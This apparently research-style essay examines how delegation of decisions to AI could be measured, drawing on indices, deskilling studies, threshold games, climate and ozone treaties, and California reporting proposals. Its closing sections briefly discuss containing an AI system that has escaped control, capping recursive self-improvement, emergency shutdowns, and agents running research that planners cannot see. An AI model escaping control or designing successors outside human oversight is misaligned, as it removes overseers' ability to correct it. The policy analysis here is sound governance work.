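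Some indices multiply their components instead of adding them. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries' health, education and income, has used a geometric mean since 2010, so that a high score in one area makes up less for a low score in another than it would in an ordinary average. The geometric mean of the three unscaled shares rises 47 percent, from 25.2 to 37.0, while their equal-weighted average rises 8 percent. But a geometric mean would be an odd choice for delegation, because the index would be zero if AI settled every trade and every work schedule but no agency decisions.

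Composite indices work much better when their components rise and fall together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores, and a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, so the exact method of combining them makes little difference. When Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues, while the top model led the previous record holder by 5 points. Delegation in trading, however, does not tend to rise and fall with delegation in public agencies.

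### An index of power between people

The AI Power Disparity Index is the closest existing design for a composite index about AI and control, but it would track the power that groups of people hold over one another through AI. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. They do not include AI systems among the actors.

For each pair of groups, the index would describe power along six dimensions, most of them from the political scientist Robert Dahl:

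- the resources that one group can draw on, such as data or money;
- the means by which it uses them, such as passing a law;
- the parts of the other group's behaviour that it can affect;
- how much it changes the probability of each action;
- what exercising the power costs the first group;
- what complying or refusing costs the second.

Four groups have power over one another in 12 directions, so a full description would have at least 72 entries.

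Control can move between companies without changing how much has been delegated to AI. Suppose every bank in a country lets the same technology company's model decide who gets a loan, and then each bank replaces it with a model of its own. The company has lost power over the banks, but the banks still delegate just as many decisions to AI.

One of the dimensions, the degree of power, would still be useful for measuring delegation. Kim and colleagues define it as how far one actor can change the probability that another takes a given action. Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative measured an AI agent's influence on analysts in this way.

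Kim and colleagues have not yet built their index. They have completed the first of ten steps and propose to work out the rest through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews with experts from all four groups. Participants would see summaries of one another's views and revise their own until the answers stopped changing much. Anonymity would stop the more powerful participants from dominating, which matters in a project about power. Experts could choose weights for a delegation index in the same way. The weights would then be more legitimate, but they still wouldn't be measurements, and a different panel's weights might turn a rise in the delegation index into a fall.

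### What "cumulative" could mean

Delegation has no obvious counterpart to the carbon dioxide that builds up in the air. A running total of every decision that people have ever delegated would be useless as a warning, because it would rise even in a year when they took back most of their control.

Delegation shares are flows. The nearest equivalent to a stock is the lost ability to take work back, which can result from closed institutions as well as lost skills and staff. For example, CME shut most of its futures trading pits in 2015, and reopening them would take more than a decision to stop using software.

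Suppose a bank automates 90 percent of its lending and keeps its 100 loan officers for the rest and for emergencies. Ten percent of the officers leave each year, and the bank trains no replacements. It would need 50 officers to run all its lending by hand.

| Years after automation | Share of lending automated | Officers left | Could the bank resume the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100 | Yes |
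| 5 | 90% | 59 | Yes |
| 7 | 90% | 48 | No |
| 10 | 90% | 35 | No |

The delegation share never changes, but by the seventh year the bank can no longer reverse its decision quickly. If it trained ten officers a year, it would keep this ability indefinitely at the same level of automation.

The table assumes that the remaining officers are as skilled as before. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors' skills decline after they start working with AI. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The study looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in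 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

A fall of 6 percentage points in three months is large, but loss of skill is only one possible reason for it. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. The centres carried out far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Examinations with the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the earlier rate without it. Since such tools usually raise detection, something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it does not establish how fast skills fade.

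A later experiment concerns people who never acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar software library, with some randomly assigned to use an AI assistant. On a quiz right after the task, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent. Those who used the assistant mainly to ask about concepts did better than those who had it write the code. A quiz given so soon can't show what happens over a career. But if the result holds up, the bank in the example could train ten officers a year and still run short of people who can do the work.

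Indicators of this stock could include how many people could still do a job unaided and how long an organisation would need to resume it. The drills that Moon and Boudreaux recommend could measure both. A drop in the delegation share could not replace these indicators, because a bank could return decisions on easy loans to its staff while losing the last people who understood the hard ones.

### Double counting and shared models

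Adding up delegation across sectors would count some decisions more than once, for example when one AI system scores a mortgage applicant and another approves the loan.

National accounts use prices to avoid a similar double counting. When a baker buys flour for £1 and sells bread for £3, statisticians count only the £2 difference as the baker's contribution. This method doesn't work for a mortgage decision, because each system's influence has no separate price. A statistician could count only the final approval, but this would leave out the credit score even where it determined the outcome, as SCHUFA's scores apparently often did.

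A total also wouldn't show how many organisations depend on the same model. Suppose ten banks each automate half of their lending, and each model has a 2 percent chance of a serious fault in any year. If each bank uses a different model and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten have a fault in the same year is about 1 in 10¹⁷. If they all use the same model, the chance is 1 in 50. In both cases, the delegation share is 50 percent and the expected number of banks affected each year is 0.2.

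A separate measure of concentration could fill this gap. US competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among ten models would score 1,000, and a market with only one model would score 10,000. Data on who owns AI chips can't substitute for data on which models people use. Five companies owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Two banks could also use different cloud companies and still depend on the same model.

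### What happens when a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (Lopopolo, 2026, *A 50-year-old economics law*). A 2026 example comes from Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's more than 85,000 staff by the number of tokens they used and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Fortune, 2026), or about 700 million per employee.

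Employees at companies including Meta and Amazon set bots to work on useless tasks to climb the rankings, according to a July article in Fortune (2026) that cites the *Financial Times*. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* describes reports of developers who ran agents on nonsense projects, some just to stay above the company average. By August, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber had scaled back or ended their leaderboards, according to LeadDev. A global count of tokens would have included the wasted work as growth in AI use.

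Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* that they thought managers were watching it anyway. So people can game a measure even if it isn't an official target.

A target for delegation would be easy to game, because a firm can change who appears to decide without changing who does. Suppose a regulator allows banks to automate at most 80 percent of their lending, and a bank that makes 100,000 loans a year automates 91 percent. It could have a clerk click "approve" on 11,000 of the automated loans, which at five seconds each would take about 15 hours a year. The bank would then comply without protecting its customers any better.

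Seeded-error tests are harder to game, since a clerk who clicks without reading will miss the planted errors. Managers could still warn staff that a test was coming, so the auditor would have to choose when to run it. No measure of delegation is likely to be as hard to manipulate as the measurement of atmospheric carbon dioxide, because a government that misreports its emissions doesn't change the reading at Mauna Loa.

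### Several indicators or one

Because the weights are so arbitrary, the obvious alternative is to publish a few indicators side by side. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, an early attempt at this, collects indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems and shows them next to recent news, without combining them. For the invented country, separate indicators would show that software's role had shrunk in trading and grown in management and government. A reader who cared most about benefit claims could see the rise from 5 to 15 percent without accepting anyone's view of how much a share trade should count.

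Separate indicators also make errors easier to find. If the definition of algorithmic trading changed, only the trading series would jump. In a composite index, the jump would look like a moderate rise in delegation in every area.

Kim and colleagues argue for a single number. In their view, the HDI and the HHI became influential because they reduce something complicated to one figure that people can follow over time, and an index can attract press coverage and build agreement on the need to act. Eight separate indicators, some rising and some falling, are unlikely to get much news coverage. The HDI's weights are also a convention, yet the index helped widen a debate that had concentrated on income.

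The comparison with the HDI is limited because the HDI combines things most people agree are good: longer lives, more schooling and higher incomes. A rise in the HDI is therefore good news under any reasonable weights, whereas more delegation can be good or bad, depending on what people hand over and whether they can take it back. Kim and colleagues consider it futile to describe an actor's total power with one absolute number, and they do not regard zero as the right value for their own index.

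A simple compromise would be to report how many of the indicators rose. Economists call this a diffusion index and use it to summarise business surveys. In the invented country, delegation rose in two of the three areas, whatever weights or scale are chosen. The count ignores the size of each change and still depends on which indicators are included. For example, a country could raise its count by splitting management into scheduling, monitoring and evaluation. But the list would be short enough to print below the count, so readers could see what had changed.

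## What the lack of a common measure means for coordination

A count of how many indicators rose is useful only if it helps people decide what to do. A shared measure can serve four purposes when governments or companies try to limit something together, and the concentration of carbon dioxide serves only one.

| Job | In climate policy | For delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Show the present position | The concentration of carbon dioxide | Separate counts for some sectors, but no total |
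| Locate a danger threshold | Studies of ice sheets and forests; negotiated temperature goals | Unknown for a society; calculable for some institutions |
| Attribute contributions | National emissions inventories | Records of companies and agencies, mostly unpublished |
| Verify promises | Expert reviews of the inventories | Audits and seeded-error tests, both rare |

Even if someone built a single measure of delegation, most of the work of coordination would remain. Climate policy has a common measure in the carbon dioxide reading at Mauna Loa, but a rise of 2 ppm in a year doesn't show whether Brazil kept its promises or whether 2 ppm was too much.

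### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

Laboratory games show how much locating the threshold can matter. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student received €11 to buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, plus €20 that could not be spent on chips. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips in total, each member lost €15.

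Players first announced non-binding pledges and then contributed once. In one version, the group knew it needed 150 chips. In the other four, it knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the number afterwards, with every value equally likely.

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss (of 10) | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
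| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0, though one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, which is where the theory predicted it would. Take a group that is on course to buy all 155 chips in the second version. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 it would have earned her, so she gains €0.95. She also adds a 10 percent risk of losing €15, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she does better to buy the chip. In the third version the range is twice as wide. Her missing chip adds a risk of only 5 percent, worth €0.75, and withholding it pays. The two sides balance when the range is

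15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips wide.

Everyone in the third version faces the same temptation, although the group gains a great deal by resisting it. If each of the ten players had bought 16 chips, they would all have gone home with €32, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes this as a switch between two kinds of game. If players know the threshold, they are in a coordination game, where cooperating is in a player's own interest as long as enough others do it too. Uncertainty about the threshold makes it a prisoner's dilemma, where a player can do better by holding back whatever the others do.

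Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that in an experimental game, uncertainty about how bad the loss would be did not undermine cooperation, while uncertainty about the location of the threshold did. Players in similar games did especially badly when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was, although early signs of willingness to contribute helped. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

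### What carries over to delegation

In all five versions of the game, players shared a unit, knew every price and saw everyone's contribution at the end, so a missing measure can't explain why they failed. But they saw the contributions only after making their own, so the experiment doesn't test whether a running total would have helped.

Delegation is in a worse position than any of the five because nobody knows even roughly how much of it would make a society lose control, and there may be no such amount. Harm could build up gradually, or each institution could have its own threshold. If there is no common threshold, fear of crossing one can't deter people, and the experiments suggest that they would cooperate less.

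Coordination is more promising within single institutions. The imaginary bank that needed 50 loan officers to run its lending by hand crossed its threshold in the seventh year, and the committee of five crossed its threshold when AI systems took a third seat. Both thresholds are exact, and the people in charge could have calculated them in advance. They also don't need to trust millions of strangers to stay on the safe side.

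The game also assumes that everyone agrees the loss is real and would suffer it equally. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect harm from accumulated delegation, but many firms would dispute those reasons, and a firm that profits from automation may expect to gain even if others lose.

The groups also differ in size. Ten students are a poor model for the millions of employers and shops that are delegating work, but a better one for the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems. For these companies, though, the temptation to hold back from cooperating probably grows with time. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step towards full automation speeds up research more than the last, because the remaining human steps limit its speed. If AI does half of a lab's research instantly, the research goes twice as fast, and handing over another tenth makes it 2.5 times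 as fast. Going from 80 to 90 percent raises the speed from five times the original to ten. Real research won't match these figures exactly, since agents take time too, but a company that keeps its last few decisions in human hands could give up a lot of speed.

Besides better measurement, a change in prices could also restore cooperation in the game. If an expensive chip cost €0.60 instead of €1, the dividing line would, by the same calculation, be a range of about 27 chips, and players in the 140-to-160 version should cooperate without knowing any more about the threshold. Nobody tested that price, but the example shows what a subsidy or a fine could do. The equivalent for delegation would be to make it cheaper for a bank to keep trained loan officers, or more expensive to dismiss them.

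### How climate agreements divide the work

Climate negotiators used a different instrument for each of the four jobs. They chose a temperature as the threshold. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 recognised a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 degrees Celsius, as Barrett and Dannenberg recount in another paper. A year later, in Cancún, governments agreed to consider 1.5 degrees, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both numbers. Scientists informed the choice, but no measurement showed an abrupt change at either temperature.

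The remaining uncertainty is wide. Barrett and Dannenberg illustrate it with an estimate that polar ice sheets tipped in the distant past somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm. In their model, countries would collectively do best by staying at 350 ppm, but if the range is too wide relative to the stakes, countries acting in their own interest would go past 550.

National inventories show how much each country emits. Countries mostly calculate these figures instead of measuring emissions at the chimney. If a country's power stations burn 100 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports 240 million tonnes. Experts review the reports. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target and submits a new one every five years, but faces no penalty for missing it. Governments also take part in a collective review every five years, and the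 first ended in 2023.

Emissions kept rising under this system and the treaties before it. When governments signed the UN's climate convention in 1992, the Mauna Loa CO2 record was 34 years old and the concentration was about 356 ppm. By 2025 the global average was 425.6 ppm. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO2 emissions of 38.2 Gt in 2026, about two thirds more than the roughly 23 Gt emitted in 1990.

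This is strong evidence that a good indicator is not enough, but weaker evidence that the indicator achieved nothing, since emissions might have grown faster if governments had still been arguing about whether the gas was accumulating. But the growth has slowed partly because solar and wind power became cheap, which lowered the cost of cutting emissions without changing what people knew about them.

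### Agreements that limit particular acts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy it, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each government reports how much of these chemicals its country produced, imported and exported. Governments did not have to agree on a safe thickness of ozone, or on how much each country had thinned it. They did need a common unit, because the Protocol weights the chemicals within each group by how strongly they deplete ozone, but that unit only had to cover a short list of similar products.

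Countries also had reasons to join and comply. Members may not trade in these chemicals with countries that stay outside, and a fund helps poorer members to switch. Barrett and Dannenberg use the trade restrictions as their example of enforcement that works where fear of crossing a threshold is too weak. The Protocol's task was easier than a climate treaty's because a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were already being developed.

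Measurements of the air still mattered because they revealed a problem that the production reports alone had not. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned chemical, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, which suggested that someone was making it again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the new CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. A bank that falsely reports human approval leaves no comparable evidence for outsiders to find.

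Nuclear test bans go further, because they prohibit an act without counting anything. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because the two superpowers could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The three countries then moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for them. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Even so, from 1999 to the end of 2024 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

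### Decisions reserved for people

A rule that reserves a decision for people resembles a test ban, because it prohibits one kind of delegation without anyone having to measure total delegation. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider such rules for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. The rules would require any group that can settle a decision to include a minimum number of people, depending on how legitimate and how reversible the decision has to be.

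If a committee of five decides by majority, requiring at least one person in every majority would allow up to two AI members, and requiring at least two people would allow only one. An inspector could check either rule from the membership list. But an AI system that writes the shortlist or advises the human members could still settle the outcome. Reserving the final signature for people can shift delegation to this earlier work, which nobody measures, just as the superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground, where the 1963 ban did not apply.

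The United States and China have both endorsed human control in military matters, in very general terms. After their presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

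Neither side could tell from either phrase whether the other was complying. An officer is involved in the decision whether they examine every target or approve a list of 500 in a minute. Two years earlier, the previous US president, Joe Biden, and Xi Jinping had affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is easier to interpret because it concerns one rare decision that a few known people can make. Neither side gains much by breaking it, whereas an army can act faster if it lets software choose targets.

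Even the nuclear commitment secures only formal authority. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a reported attack and only an AI system's account to go on might have little real authority.

Outsiders cannot verify any of these promises the way they can verify a nuclear test ban with seismometers. A missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program chose its target. Governments would have to either show each other records of how they reached their decisions, which armies are very reluctant to do, or limit something more visible, such as weapons that a person has no way to call off.

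### Reporting rules for AI companies

Lawmakers have begun to ask for data on delegation, though mainly from AI companies about their own research. In California, which has gone furthest, the Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues. These levels would be similar to those behind Anthropic's figure of 26 percent.

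The recommendation is part of a larger package, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

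The words "without human input" could make the cap easy to avoid. A company whose agents designed a new model from start to finish could have one researcher approve the plan, and that approval would count as human input. Jackson discusses the same difficulty of separating routine AI development from recursive self-improvement in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Automation levels would show a regulator that AI led the work even though a person had approved it, but only if companies reported them for each line of research and not just as a company-wide average.

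None of this was law in early December 2026. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom said on 1 December that he planned an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed. A new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to hold a special session, which would let the laws take effect sooner. Becerra has called the recommendations a starting point to build on.

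| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company |
| California, SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | A framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems |
| California, agency recommendations | Bills drafted, none passed | Automation levels, among much else |
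| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Safety and security protocols |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Safety frameworks; emergency powers for the commerce secretary |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Proposal by an advocacy group | Disclosure of how companies use AI to develop new models |
| EU, code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Safety reports to the EU's AI Office |

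LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) confirms the date of the second California law, and *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the advocacy group's plan. Several related bills were pending in Congress, including one from August 2026 to monitor AI systems that improve themselves. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

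Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about how much research companies have handed over to AI systems. They suggest that policymakers clarify that current duties already cover this information. SB 53 is a plausible place to start, because a company can hardly assess the risk of using its models internally without considering what it lets them decide. But those assessments go to a state office and are exempt from California's public records law, so the public and other companies would not see them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California implements SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

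These reporting rules would reveal nothing about a bank's loans or a ministry's benefit refusals. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, including those that score borrowers, but it does not make lenders publish how often anyone does so.

### Measurement or incentives

Pistillo and colleagues believe that governments can't respond to what they can't see. A plan to slow AI research, or to contain a system that has escaped control, could fail if its planners assume people are running research that agents actually run. Moon and Boudreaux likewise worry that unless someone tracks changes over time, institutions could pass the point of no return without noticing, because no single change looks catastrophic.

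Past agreements give more support to the view that incentives and verification come first. Governments failed for decades to cut emissions despite having an excellent indicator, but they phased out CFCs using production reports, trade restrictions and a fund. The students in Magdeburg failed even though they had exact information about every chip. A company that would lose customers by keeping people in charge will not keep them there because a national index of delegation has risen by three points.

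But incentives also require measurement. A regulator can't fine a bank for approvals its staff gave without reading unless it can detect them, and a company that agrees to slow down if its rivals do will want evidence that they have slowed down. Both need something much narrower than a society-wide total: a definition of the decision that people must make, a record of who made it, and a test of whether that person was paying attention.

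A broad measure would still help find delegation that has moved elsewhere. If a law reserved the final decision on benefits for officials, and agencies responded by letting AI decide what evidence the officials saw, every report under the law would look reassuring. Only someone who looked beyond the reserved decision would find the change, much as researchers found the CFC-11 emissions by sampling the air. Repeated surveys and audits of whole institutions could do some of this without combining everything into one number.

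Much delegation also needs no international coordination. A financial regulator can require every bank in its country to keep enough trained loan officers to resume lending by hand, and no bank then loses business to a domestic rival by complying. The regulator doesn't have to know how much work is delegated to trading or scheduling software. Delegation in military decisions and AI research is harder to limit, because a country or company that holds back may fall behind competitors that its government can't regulate. In these areas, the parties most need to verify each other's promises but are least willing to open their records.
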